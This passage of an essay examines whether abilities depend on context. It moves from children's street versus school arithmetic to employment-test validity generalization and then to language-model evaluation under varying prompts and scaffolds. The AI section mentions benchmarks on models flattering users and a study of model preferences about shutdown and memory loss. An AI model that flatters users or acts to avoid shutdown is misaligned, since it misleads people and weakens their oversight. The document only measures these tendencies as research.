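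A fairer comparison uses the same numbers and operations and changes only the wording. The team did this with addition and multiplication, setting some problems as bare sums and others as short stories. The working children got 64 per cent of the bare sums and 72 per cent of the stories right, while the school children got 78 per cent and 73 per cent. The wording affected the two groups in opposite directions, but both effects were much smaller than the gap between performance at a market stall and on a division test.

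### Two abilities, a blocked ability, or two methods

A child who gives the right change but fails at written subtraction differs from the pianist without a piano, because nothing the child needs is missing. The child may have separate abilities for the market and school. Or the child may have a single ability, and either the school format blocks it or the child uses a worse method at school.

If there are two abilities, it should be possible to improve one without improving the other. Banerjee and colleagues found some evidence of this. Working children who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the story about Vishal. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not decide who stayed in school, and children who stay may differ from children who leave. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, a study of child sellers in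 Brazil, also found evidence that the two kinds of arithmetic mix, because sellers who had been to school used a limited part of their school mathematics at work.

If an unfamiliar format is blocking the ability, removing that obstacle should raise scores quickly. The Delhi team tried to remove it in several ways. They reassured the working children and suggested thinking of an abstract problem in terms of something familiar. The suggestion lowered scores by 2 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The team also chose the story about Vishal because school children often solve word problems, but only 1 per cent of the school children solved it. Some other obstacle may have blocked the ability, but these results count against the ones the team tried to remove.

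If the children have one ability and two methods, their success should depend on the method even when the setting stays the same. The best example is a child in Recife who was asked to add 420 and 80 on the formal test and wrote 130, apparently after mixing up two written procedures. When the examiner asked how, the child started again out loud, counting up in hundreds, and after a false start said 500. The test, the examiner and the sum were the same, but the child had gone back to the street method.

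We would learn more by randomly assigning many sellers to solve the same school problems either in their heads or on paper. In a weaker test, the Delhi team suggested to working children that they round the numbers, as many of them did at work, and scores rose by only 1 percentage point. Either rounding doesn't help much with those problems or a hint isn't enough to make children use it.

In *Revisiting Mathematics in and out of School*, Carraher and Schliemann, two of the Recife researchers, recall that they were tempted to say they had found a "different mathematics" but came to think this was too crude. To take 58 from 253, a seller might first take away 53, which leaves 200, and then take away the other 5. A pupil would work through the columns from right to left and borrow where necessary. Both get 195 because both methods follow the same laws of arithmetic, even if the seller couldn't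 state them.

I think the explanation that the children use two methods fits the evidence best, but it doesn't tell us how many abilities they have. If we identify an ability by what it achieves, the seller and the pupil have the same ability, because both can subtract. Lyons's rule distinguishes belief-forming processes by their algorithms, and the seller and the pupil use different algorithms, so under that rule there are two processes.

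The children's methods also help clarify what counts as a change of context. The market affects a child's score partly by changing how the child calculates, so perhaps the method is the parameter, and the place is a variable except where it changes the method. The Delhi results give this some support. When asked about an imaginary sale of their own goods at the usual price, 96 per cent of the working children were right, about as many as in real sales. This share fell to 88 per cent with a new price, 69 per cent with a second item and 61 per cent with two items sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by number instead of weight. Meanwhile, the share using pen and paper rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

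But the children switched methods gradually, and some never did. That series has no obvious point where one context ends and another begins. Changing the price lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, but it would be odd to say that a child needs a new ability for each price.

### The dispute over situated learning

The Recife study also became part of a wider argument about education. Supporters of "situated learning" held that much of what people learn is specific to the environment where they learn it, as Viadero (1996) reported in *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited*. That year John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon, cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique of the movement.

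Their best argument was that learning is bound to its setting to different degrees, and that psychologists can find out why. People who learn to read in a classroom can read a menu or a road sign. People who have learned one text editor learn another faster, and they save more time when the two share more steps. In a longer paper, *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*, they defended breaking knowledge into elements that people can study, and sometimes learn, outside the setting where they will use them. Orchestral players, for example, spend more time practising alone than together.

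They also thought that people had read too much into the Recife study. They said it showed at most that street skills don't carry over to school, not that school arithmetic is useless to a street seller. The Delhi study has since tested whether school arithmetic carries over to selling, with mixed results. It carried over well to imaginary sales on paper, but very badly to pretend sales that the children had to complete in their heads within four minutes.

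James Greeno, an educational psychologist who defended the situated view, replied in 1997. According to MAA's *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, his main complaint was that supporters of situated learning didn't make the claims that Anderson and colleagues had attacked. Matuschak notes in *On Claims That Answer the Wrong Questions* that Greeno accepted that people transfer what they learn. But Greeno wanted to study interactive systems of people and their surroundings instead of units of knowledge inside a person.

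This is Greeno's best argument, and it resembles the one Barack and Jaegle make about intelligence. Asking whether knowledge transfers from the market to the school assumes that knowledge is something the child carries around. We could instead ask how the child, the goods and the customer interact, and which parts of that interaction are also possible in a classroom. A schoolchild can do sums on paper that they can't do in their head, so it makes some sense to study the child and the paper together.

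Anderson and colleagues replied that the disagreement was not only philosophical. According to Matuschak's *Situative Versus Cognitive Perspectives*, they pointed out that cognitive psychology arose because behaviourism, which avoided talk of mental processes, couldn't model complex human skills. Cognitive psychologists had since made progress by working out those processes, and Matuschak doubts that proponents of the situated view were even trying to build such models. This challenge seems fair. Greeno's approach could describe the falling scores in Delhi, but to predict them we would need to know which steps a new price or a second item adds, and how much harder each step makes the sum.

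### When a circumstance is neutral

Psychologists who design tests have a more formal way of asking whether a circumstance matters. They call it measurement invariance. Let X be a person's score, t the ability that the test is supposed to measure, and V some circumstance, such as the wording of the questions or whether the child works in a market. V is neutral for the test if

P(X | t, V) = P(X | t).

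Once we know someone's ability, knowing V doesn't help us predict their score. Groups can still have different scores, because more members of one group may have the ability.

Suppose half of the working children in a town are strong at arithmetic and half are weak, while a quarter of the schoolchildren are strong and the rest are weak. We give both groups two questions.

| Invented results: correct answers | Working children | School children |
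|---|---|---|
| Question A, strong children | 80% | 80% |
| Question A, weak children | 40% | 40% |
| Question A, everyone | 60% | 50% |
| Question B, strong children | 70% | 80% |
| Question B, weak children | 30% | 40% |
| Question B, everyone | 50% | 50% |

Question A passes because children of equal ability have equal chances of getting it right. The working children do better on it overall only because more of them have high ability. Question B fails because, at each level of ability, a working child is 10 percentage points less likely to get it right than a child in the other group, even though the two groups get the same overall score. Someone who looked only at the overall scores would probably suspect Question A instead.

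When researchers can assign V at random, they don't always need to measure t. Random assignment makes the groups equally able on average, so their scores should be about the same if V is neutral. By this standard, the choice between bare sums and stories in Delhi was not neutral. It also changed the school children's lead over the working children, which was 14 percentage points on the bare sums and only 1 on the stories. If the two groups' problems were equally hard, a test of only bare sums would have made the working children look much weaker at arithmetic than a test of stories would.

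Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up in the market, so they do need to know t for that comparison. They can't observe t directly, so they have to estimate it from the children's answers to other questions, which they must assume are neutral.

The result can depend on which questions we assume measure ability fairly. Suppose we use written sums to estimate ability, and compare a seller with a school child who got the same number right. The seller will probably do much better on market problems, so those problems will seem to favour sellers. If we use market problems to estimate ability instead, the written sums will seem unfair to sellers. The children's answers are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which questions to trust. If every question on a test were harder for sellers than for equally able school children, and by the same amount, none would stand out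 and the sellers would seem less able.

The same thing happens with Otto. If t is his ability to find his way from memory, a test that lets him consult his notebook is not neutral, because the notebook raises his score without improving his memory. If t is his ability to find his way with whatever he has in his pockets, the notebook increases t itself, and the test may be neutral. We can use measurement invariance to check which circumstances distort a measurement, but only after we have decided which ability to measure.

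## Employment tests that seemed to work differently in every workplace

In Kolkata, the gap between the children's market scores and their school scores was far too wide to be due to chance. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose and manage staff, believed for more than fifty years that they had found a similar effect of setting in workplaces, but much of it turned out to be statistical noise.

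What seemed to vary in this case was the worth of a test, not anybody's ability. Many employers give applicants a test of reasoning, vocabulary or arithmetic, hoping that people who do well on it will also do well at work. To find out whether they do, psychologists compare workers' scores with a measure of their performance, usually a supervisor's rating. They call the correlation between the two the test's validity. It is 1 if scores and ratings rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 if they show no such tendency. A group of clerks could take all their abilities with them to a new office, and a reasoning test might still predict their ratings in the old office but not in the new one. (This is a separate question from measurement invariance.)

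Studies of similar tests for similar jobs gave very different validities. Most psychologists concluded that validity was specific to each workplace, a view known as the situational specificity hypothesis. The usual explanation was that good performance consisted of different things in different jobs, and that job analysts couldn't process information well enough to notice the differences. Nobody identified the features responsible. An employer who accepted the hypothesis couldn't rely on a study from another firm and had to run a new one.

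When a test failed in a new office, psychologists assumed that something about the office explained the failure. We had to treat Otto's failed trips the same way when we read the autofink test strictly.

### Sixty-eight workers

Frank Schmidt, of the US Civil Service Commission, and John Hunter, of Michigan State University, challenged this belief in their 1977 paper *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization*. They called it one of the "orthodoxies" of their field and explored whether the variation came from how researchers carried out their studies. The most important source was sampling error, the difference between the result for the people who happen to be in a study and the result for everyone like them.

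Statisticians have long known how much variation to expect from sampling error. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, recommend calculating it for a set of studies as

variance = (1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

where r is the mean correlation across the studies and N is the number of people in each.

Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.22 with performance in every workplace, and each employer tests 68 people. The variance of the observed correlations is then (1 − 0.22²)² / 67, or about 0.0135, which gives a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 0.12. Roughly 95 per cent of results should fall within two standard deviations of the true figure, or between about 0 and 0.45. One employer could conclude that the test was useless and another that it was excellent, although it worked equally well for both.

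Checking whether each result was statistically significant made the confusion worse. In a study of 68 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to pass the usual test. Since the true correlation is 0.22, only a little over 40 per cent of the studies would pass. A psychologist who counted the rest as failures would report that the employment test worked in fewer than half of the workplaces.

Studies of this size were common. One set that Schmidt and colleagues analysed contained 57 correlations between general ability tests and performance in typing, filing and similar jobs, based on an average of 65 people each.

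### One setting cut into many

The situational specificity hypothesis predicts that a test's validity will vary between settings, and that it will stay constant within a setting as long as the job, the test and the organisation stay the same. Employers relied on the second prediction whenever they treated a small study of their own staff as an accurate guide to how well a test worked there.

In 1985 Schmidt, Hunter and two colleagues tested the second prediction with a study of 1,455 people in a single setting. They divided the sample into many small studies and found that the validities varied widely, and that only some were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for all of the variation.

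If the researchers divided people up at random, only sampling error could have made the small studies differ, so that part of the result was inevitable. The more informative finding was that validities varied about as much within one workplace as they typically did between workplaces, because psychologists had taken that amount of variation as evidence that workplaces differed. A later study, *Situational Specificity and Within-Setting Validity Variability*, found great variation within a workplace for both a composite test and a psychomotor test, which measures physical coordination.

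These results removed the main evidence for differences between workplaces, but they did not show that there were none. When two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up, and the larger one can hide the smaller. In the example with 68 people per study, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of 0.12. If true validity also varied between workplaces with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total would rise only to 0.13, an increase too small to notice by looking at the results.

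### Subtracting the noise

In validity generalization, Schmidt and Hunter's method, researchers collect many studies, work out how much variance the known sources of error should have produced, and subtract it from the variance in the results. They treat these sources as "artefacts", features of the studies and not of the relation between ability and work.

Apart from sampling error, the main artefacts are unreliable measurement and range restriction. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this unreliability weakens any correlation with their ratings. Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less in their test scores than applicants do, perhaps because the employer rejected everyone with a low score. If applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores, a correlation of 0.25 among employees corresponds to one of about 0.36 among applicants.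 Firms differ in how reliable their ratings are and how selectively they hire, so these artefacts can also make a test's validity seem to vary between firms.

The 1993 paper applied the method to clerical jobs. Schmidt and colleagues used 32 sets of studies from the 1920s to the 1970s, each covering one kind of test and one family of jobs. They made three improvements to the calculation, one after another.

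| Calculation | Share of variance due to artefacts | Estimated spread of true validities |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 70% | 0.150 |
| Better correction for range restriction | 70% | 0.133 |
| Mean correlation used in the sampling-error formula | 74% | 0.126 |
| Less precise kinds of correlation left out | 82% | 0.106 |

The second improvement was to put the mean correlation into the formula for sampling variance, where earlier analyses had used each study's own correlation. If the true correlation is 0.20, the earlier method understates the sampling variance by 23 per cent for a study that happens to find 0.40, but overstates it by only 9 per cent for one that happens to find 0. These errors don't cancel out, so the earlier method attributes too little of the variation to sampling error and too much to differences between workplaces.

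The 82 per cent figure still leaves room for validity to vary considerably between workplaces. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if 18 per cent of the variance remains, the remaining standard deviation is 42 per cent of the original. Correcting for range restriction and unreliable ratings makes it larger. With a standard deviation of 0.106 around an average validity of, say, 0.40, a tenth of workplaces would have a true validity below 0.26 and another tenth above 0.54.

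Typing and dictation tests were an exception to the average. Artefacts explained only 33 per cent of the variance for these tests, and the estimated spread was 0.32. At the other extreme, artefacts explained 377 per cent of the variance in one set of seven correlations, which means the correlations were closer together than sampling error would normally leave them. This can easily happen by luck in such a small set.

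Schmidt and colleagues argued that even 0.106 was too high, because they could not correct for six further artefacts, including errors in the original data. They described a case in which each study has 60 people and the true correlation is always 0.40, but range restriction adds to the sampling error. Their method would typically give a spread of about 0.09 in this case, even though the true spread is zero. That is close to the 0.097 they found for the five main kinds of ability test.

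They concluded that true validity varied either extremely little or not at all between settings for similar jobs. They admitted that even large data sets could hardly distinguish the two possibilities, and treated them as "substantively the same hypothesis" because the practical implications were the same.

### Differences too small to detect

Critics pointed out that a method can miss real differences because the studies are too small or too few. *Statistical power of tests of the situational specificity hypothesis* (Greener, Ashworth and colleagues, 1983) was a cautionary note on this problem. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that exists.

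Suppose that, in the earlier example, true validity averages 0.22 but varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 0.067. A tenth of workplaces then have a validity below 0.13 and another tenth have one above 0.31, so the test works more than twice as well in some places as in others. With ten studies of 68 people, a standard significance test would detect this variation only about 18 per cent of the time.

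A common rule of thumb would also miss this variation. If known artefacts explained at least 75 per cent of the variance, analysts treated the rest as artefact too. In this example, sampling error produces exactly 75 per cent, so they would conclude that validity was the same everywhere. *A note on validity generalization procedures* (James, Mulaik and Demaree, 1986) recommended raising the threshold to 90 per cent. Even then, with 68 people per study, analysts could conclude that validity was the same everywhere when it was below 0.17 in a tenth of workplaces and above 0.27 in another tenth.

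James and his co-authors also argued that validity generalization rests on a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. If validity is the same everywhere, artefacts should explain the variation in results. Artefacts do explain it, but it doesn't follow that validity is the same everywhere, because other models could fit the same results. The logical point is correct, but evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it, and the support is strong if the evidence would be unlikely were the hypothesis false. Ten small studies could easily produce such results even if validity varied. With hundreds of studies, or much larger ones, the argument for stable validity is considerably better than the charge of fallacy suggests.

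Validity generalization assumes that artefacts and real effects of the setting are independent. James, Mulaik and colleagues later challenged this assumption in *Validity Generalization in the Context of Situational Models* (1992), arguing that the reliability of performance measures may depend on the workplace features that affect validity.

In a factory where a conveyor belt sets everyone's pace, workers' output hardly differs, so supervisors' ratings are mostly noise. A reasoning test can't predict those ratings, although it may predict ratings well in a workshop where people set their own pace. The conveyor belt is a real feature of the factory and the reason ability matters so little there, but an analyst who attributes the difference in prediction between the two workplaces to unreliable ratings will remove it as an artefact.

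One of the six remaining artefacts on Schmidt and colleagues' list raises the same difficulty. They say that validity looks lower when employees differ widely in experience. If we want to know how ability relates to performance among equally experienced workers, that variation is a distortion to remove. But for an employer with both novices and veterans on staff, it is part of the setting in which the test has to work. We can use statistics to measure how much the variation matters, but whether it belongs to the context depends on which of these two relations we want to know about.

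### Is generalizability a myth?

If uncorrected errors caused the remaining variance, sorting the studies by the kind of job or test should do little to reduce it. Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017) tested this in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, using 741 groupings of results from 24 articles on ability tests, interviews and other topics in workplace psychology. As the groupings became more specific, the unexplained variance fell by an average of 73.1 per cent.

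This suggests that much of the leftover variance reflects real differences that the broader groupings had mixed together. But more specific groupings contain fewer studies, and Tett and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the averages and spreads less certain. Only 4.6 per cent of the 741 groupings met their strict standards for generalizing a result.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization* that validity generalization implies that most of a test's validities, if not all, are positive and useful. They said their critics had instead attacked the claim that a test's validity is the same in every setting. To check whether most validities are useful, an analyst subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from the mean validity, which gives a value that the validities in about 90 per cent of settings should exceed. If that value is high enough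 to be useful, an employer can adopt the test without a local study.

This is a reasonable defence of the weaker claim, but the 1993 paper had also argued for a stronger one, that the validity of the main kinds of ability test had essentially no variation between settings. The weaker claim could be true even if the tests had a different validity in every workplace. Similarly, Otto's notebook could help him in nearly every neighbourhood without helping him equally in all of them.

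### Lower averages and larger samples

The average validity of ability tests now looks much lower than it did in the 1990s. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter estimated it at 0.51 for tests of general mental ability. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the validities of hiring methods were "considerably lower than previously thought".

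The main reason was an error in correcting for range restriction. In some studies, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. Range restriction is often severe in these studies because the employer may have used the test to decide whom to hire. In about 80 per cent of studies, however, researchers test current employees, who were almost never hired using that test, so their range of scores is usually not much narrower than that of applicants. Earlier analysts had estimated the correction from the first kind of study and applied it to both.

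In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a revised average validity of 0.31 for general ability tests, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across settings. About a tenth of settings would therefore have a validity below 0.13, and another tenth above 0.49. The researchers stress that an average can mislead employers when validity varies this much.

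*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average validity was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them, with a remaining spread of 0.09 and 0.11 respectively. The samples averaged 266 people, so sampling error should have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.06. If the 0.09 is what remained after removing sampling error, as is usual, then sampling error accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variance. The data for clerical jobs had looked very different, partly because so many of those studies were small.

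The new figures don't revive the situational specificity hypothesis in its old form, which was about hidden differences between workplaces with the same job and the same test. Sackett and colleagues suggest more ordinary sources of variation. Researchers may use one label for distinct tests, some organisations design their hiring procedures more carefully than others, and jobs make different demands. Researchers also differ in what they count as good performance. Some may include only how well people do their tasks, while others add helpfulness to colleagues.

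Some older evidence supports the same conclusion. Schmidt and colleagues describe three projects from 1982. In each, a single research team used the same tests and performance measures in several organisations. On average, artefacts explained all the variation between the organisations. Perhaps, then, the parameters are mostly things we can name, such as the kind of job or the way supervisors rate people, and the particular workplace is a variable. The three projects are limited evidence for this, since a study can easily miss small differences.

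Researchers still disagree about how much these tests are worth. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for their continued use in hiring and admissions.

### Building a test that travels

Another way to deal with differences between settings is to design a test that works despite them. Some employers use questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds and attitudes, with questions such as how much recognition they usually get for their accomplishments. Psychologists widely believed that a scoring system developed in one company wouldn't work in another. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, suspected that the problem came from choosing questions based on results from a single company.

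The developers of one questionnaire tried 128 questions on more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations and kept only the 41 that predicted performance in all five of the groups they studied. When Rothstein and colleagues checked the scores of about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organisations, the questionnaire's validity generalized across organisations.

They took this as further evidence against situational specificity. The result does show that a test of this kind can work across many organisations. But the developers had discarded any question that failed in one of the groups, and some of those questions may have depended on the workplace just as much as people had believed. Similarly, someone could build an intelligence test entirely from tasks that each person does equally well in every setting. People's scores would then be steady across settings, but this would tell us very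 little about whether their intelligence was steady too.

### How many trips Otto would need

Otto's ten mornings and ten evenings with the notebook gave us no reason to think that the time of day matters, but they don't rule out a difference. Suppose he arrives on 90 per cent of mornings and 80 per cent of evenings. If we watched ten of each, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that he arrived on at least as many evenings as mornings. We would need to watch about 200 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

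An employer can often ignore a difference that is too small to detect, because it wouldn't change whom she hires. That is why Schmidt and colleagues could treat "no variation" and "hardly any variation" as the same hypothesis. Barack and Jaegle can't reason this way, because they want to know which systems really are intelligent. If any difference in Otto's disposition made a new context, a difference of one arrival in a thousand trips would make one, just as losing his notebook would.

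They can still use a method from the 1985 study, which measured how much results vary within one context before taking variation between two as evidence of a real difference. But the method works only if some cases already count as belonging to the same context. The researchers treated 1,455 people as working in one setting, although those people presumably differed in their experience and in how they felt on the day of the test. If the researchers had counted each of these differences as a change of setting, they would have had one person in each setting and no way to calculate a correlation, which is the same problem as with Otto's forty trips.

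## Language models whose scores change with the test conditions

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to produce more of it. Researchers can give it the same test a thousand times and change only the wording, because each run can start with no trace of the last one. An office clerk would remember the questions and get bored. Researchers can therefore study one circumstance at a time, far more cleanly than anyone could in the markets of Delhi, and many circumstances affect the model's score.

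Most tests of language models use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers turn each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and may add a list of possible answers, a few solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. They also choose the software around the model, which may let the model use a calculator, call it several times on different parts of a task, or block some of its answers.

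Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested five models on questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, with and without the usual list of possible answers. The models scored 9.2 percentage points higher with the list. Some of this gap may come from the marking, because a program picked out the chosen option when there was a list, while another language model judged the free answers. The comparison was part of an experiment on five benchmarks that collected 1,100 answers in each of four test arrangements, or about 220 per benchmark on average.

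Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a model that guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time. Gringras also cites evidence that models often answer by ruling out the worst options, which they can't do without a list. But the models scored 19.6 points higher without the list on another benchmark, which measures whether a model resists agreeing with a user's opinions just to please them.

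A score on MMLU might describe the model alone, or only the model together with a list of answer choices. If we choose the second description, it is hard to see why we shouldn't include the rest of the prompt too. The objection about Otto's morning and evening then applies to a model that can receive endlessly many different prompts.

### What a model can do when it "tries"

We could instead treat wording and software like the pianist's missing piano, as things that help or hinder an ability without being part of it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) takes roughly this approach. On its definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

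In their sense, a model tries to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when we ask for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we write "plus" instead of the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything also gets the sum right, but it will still answer 57 after we change the numbers, so it wasn't trying to add.

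This condition is meant to exclude lucky and memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who tries to tell real Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has memorised the right answer for every vase in the test, his perfect score is no evidence that he can spot a forgery. Researchers who tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on cause and effect found that it had largely memorised one of the standard question sets.

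If Kevin can spot forgeries, he doesn't lose the ability in a badly lit room. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another had the capability all along, so Harding and Sharadin avoid the objection about Otto's morning and evening.

The definition is very generous because it requires success under only *some* set of conditions. Suppose a prompt contains a full grammar and dictionary of a language that the model has never seen, and the model then translates new sentences reliably. It tries to translate and succeeds, so by the definition it could translate the language before anyone showed it the grammar. Harding and Sharadin do exclude prompts that let a model succeed by repeating what the user has just told it, but this model isn't doing that. By the same rule, Otto can find the museum efficiently even when his notebook is at the hotel, because he does so when he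 has it with him.

For many purposes we want to know something narrower, such as what a model will do in a particular product. Harding and Sharadin say that we must then specify which conditions stay fixed and which can vary. In an ordinary chat application, the company fixes the software and users vary the prompt. In a customer service system where people choose from a menu of questions, the company may fix the prompt too. The intended use, rather than any property of the model, therefore determines what counts as the context.

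They make a similar choice about where the model ends. They identify it with the mathematical function at its core, which takes in text broken into small pieces and scores each possible next piece. They treat everything else, including the rule for choosing a piece from those scores, as a background condition. They call this choice "largely conventional" and suggest that if a piece of software stays the same in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. On that view, a calculator could become part of a model because testers stopped running the model without one. That seems fine as a rule for reporting results, but Barack and Jaegle could hardly accept it as an account of what is intelligent.

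The definition also changes what counts as a fair comparison. If two models respond differently to the same prompt, using that prompt for both may favour one of them. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. This is reasonable, but the result will depend on how hard the researchers look. A company might try a thousand prompts on its own model and ten on a rival's. A model that fails every test may also still succeed in conditions nobody has tried.

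### Splitting up the variation

We also need to know how much the test conditions affect scores. Educational psychologists have had a method for measuring this since 1972, when Lee Cronbach and several colleagues published a book on generalizability theory.

Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* how to apply the theory to language models. The researcher first chooses what to measure, such as how models differ in arithmetic. They then list the conditions that could have been different, such as the wording of the prompt, and say which alternatives would have been equally acceptable. They declare a condition fixed if the conclusion is only about the versions tested, or random if those versions are a sample from a larger pool. Finally, they test every model under every condition and work out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

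Suppose we give three models the same arithmetic problems in four wordings.

| Invented results: per cent correct | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| Model C | 65 | 70 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

Model A scores 10 points above average, and scores on wording 1 are 5 points above average. If these were the only two influences, A would score 85 on wording 1. It scores 95, and the 10 points left over are an interaction, an effect of the particular combination of model and wording. Across the table, three of the leftovers are 10, three are −10 and six are zero. The sum of their squares is 600, which we divide by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 to get an interaction variance of 100.

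The models' averages of 80, 70 and 60 also have a variance of 100, but some of that comes from which wordings we happened to use. Averaging over four wordings divides the interaction variance by four, so it contributes 25 of the 100. The other 75 comes from differences between the models themselves.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation between the models' averages that we could expect to persist with other wordings:

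G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of conditions)

With four wordings, G is 75 / (75 + 25), or 0.75. With only one wording, it would be 75 / (75 + 100), or about 0.43, and we would need twelve to reach 0.90. (In practice the leftovers also include luck, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers can repeat each test to separate the two.)

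A wording that lowered every model's score by 5 points would not affect G, since it wouldn't change how the models compare. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a model could get 70 per cent right. Kishore describes a second coefficient that counts such shifts as error.

Testers can easily miss an interaction if they only repeat the same test. Kishore shows this with simulated data in which language models grade 120 short pieces of writing by people learning English. Each model graded very consistently when it used the same instructions five times, with a typical agreement of 0.93. But the coefficient for a single grading was only 0.74 when another model or another wording of the instructions was treated as equally acceptable. Five gradings by one model with one wording raised it to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

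### Fixed or sampled

In the arithmetic example, we treated the four wordings as a sample. If we had cared only about those four and declared them fixed, the 25 points of variance from the interaction would have counted as real differences between the models under those wordings rather than as error, and G would have been 100 / 100, or 1. With the same scores, we would have been making a narrower claim, limited to those four wordings. In Kishore's simulation, declaring the examiners fixed raises the coefficient for the largest comparable set of gradings from 0.93 to 0.98, and Kishore says that researchers should state which claim they are making.

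A fixed condition is like a parameter in Barack and Jaegle's reply, and a sampled one is like a variable. Changing a fixed wording means we are measuring something else, while changing a sampled wording gives us another measurement of the same thing. If we fix every condition, we get the statistical form of a maximally specific property. According to the theory, the coefficient is then perfect, apart from luck, for any set of models that differ at all, but we learn nothing from the score about any other occasion.

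The theory doesn't specify which conditions to fix. Kishore calls the choice of acceptable prompts a substantive decision, not a technical one. Two prompts that order the same instructions differently may both be acceptable, but a prompt that adds a new criterion measures something different. To tell a harmless rewording from a new test, the researcher must already know what the test is supposed to measure. Test designers face the same problem when they decide whether market sums or written sums are the fair measure of a child's arithmetic.

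### Safety scores and preferences

Gringras used generalizability theory to study the safety of six models, in the versions available in February 2026. The main study had 60,112 scored answers from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, agreeing with users to please them, and refusing the right requests. The models answered either directly or inside one of three "scaffolds", programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold gave the model simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer, and the third split each question into parts and combined the results.

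Neither the tools nor the critic changed the average safety score by more than 2 points. Splitting the questions into parts lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently in part because the copies of the model that worked on the parts usually didn't receive the list of possible answers. Without it, they were answering open-ended questions, although the final step restored the list.

Overall, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark 15.1 per cent. But a scaffold can have large effects on individual models that cancel out in the average. On the questions about pleasing users, the scaffold that split up questions lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, an average rise of just 1 point.

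The coefficient for a single combined safety score was 0.251. If benchmarks had been the only sampled condition, our formula would imply that the interaction variance was about twelve times the model variance. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score might be useless for telling which models are safer, or it might be quite dependable. This much uncertainty is expected with six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model, but does not claim that the true coefficient is zero.

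I am not sure the four benchmarks should count as a sample from one pool. A model that avoids social bias may still flatter people, and we need not treat these as two measurements of one quality called safety. The low coefficient might mean that the benchmarks measure safety poorly, or that there is no single quality for them to measure.

The same question arises about preferences. Some researchers want to know what language models prefer, in case the models have interests that matter morally. Their published findings disagree, but the studies used different models, questions and methods. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and the subjects of the questions the same and changed only the method, or "instrument". Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. One instrument made the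 model choose between two outcomes, two measured how much of an outcome it would accept in return for points, one asked for a rate of exchange, and one asked the model to predict its own choice.

Hung then looked at how differently the models ranked the outcomes. Only 12.4 per cent of that variation stayed the same across instruments, and the other 87.6 per cent depended on the combination of model, instrument and outcome. With five instruments, the formula gives 12.4 / (12.4 + 87.6 / 5), or about 0.41. Hung's own figure is 0.348, because it also counts differences between repeated runs as error. On that basis, it would take about 38 instruments to reach 0.80.

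Some of this might reflect the analysis rather than the models. Hung ran the analysis on artificial data with no instrument effect, and the share that seemed to depend on the instrument was below 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. In the real data, the share stayed above 77 per cent when Hung left out any one instrument or model, so the effect is probably large. However, three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, so the main result covers only five.

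A low coefficient here could mean either that the models have stable preferences that most of the instruments measure badly, or that they have no stable preferences and respond differently to each kind of question. Harding and Sharadin would presumably want to check first whether a model was trying to report a preference at all. We can't determine this from the coefficient, but a low one is good reason not to infer a model's preferences from a single instrument.

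### Does the same hold for capabilities?

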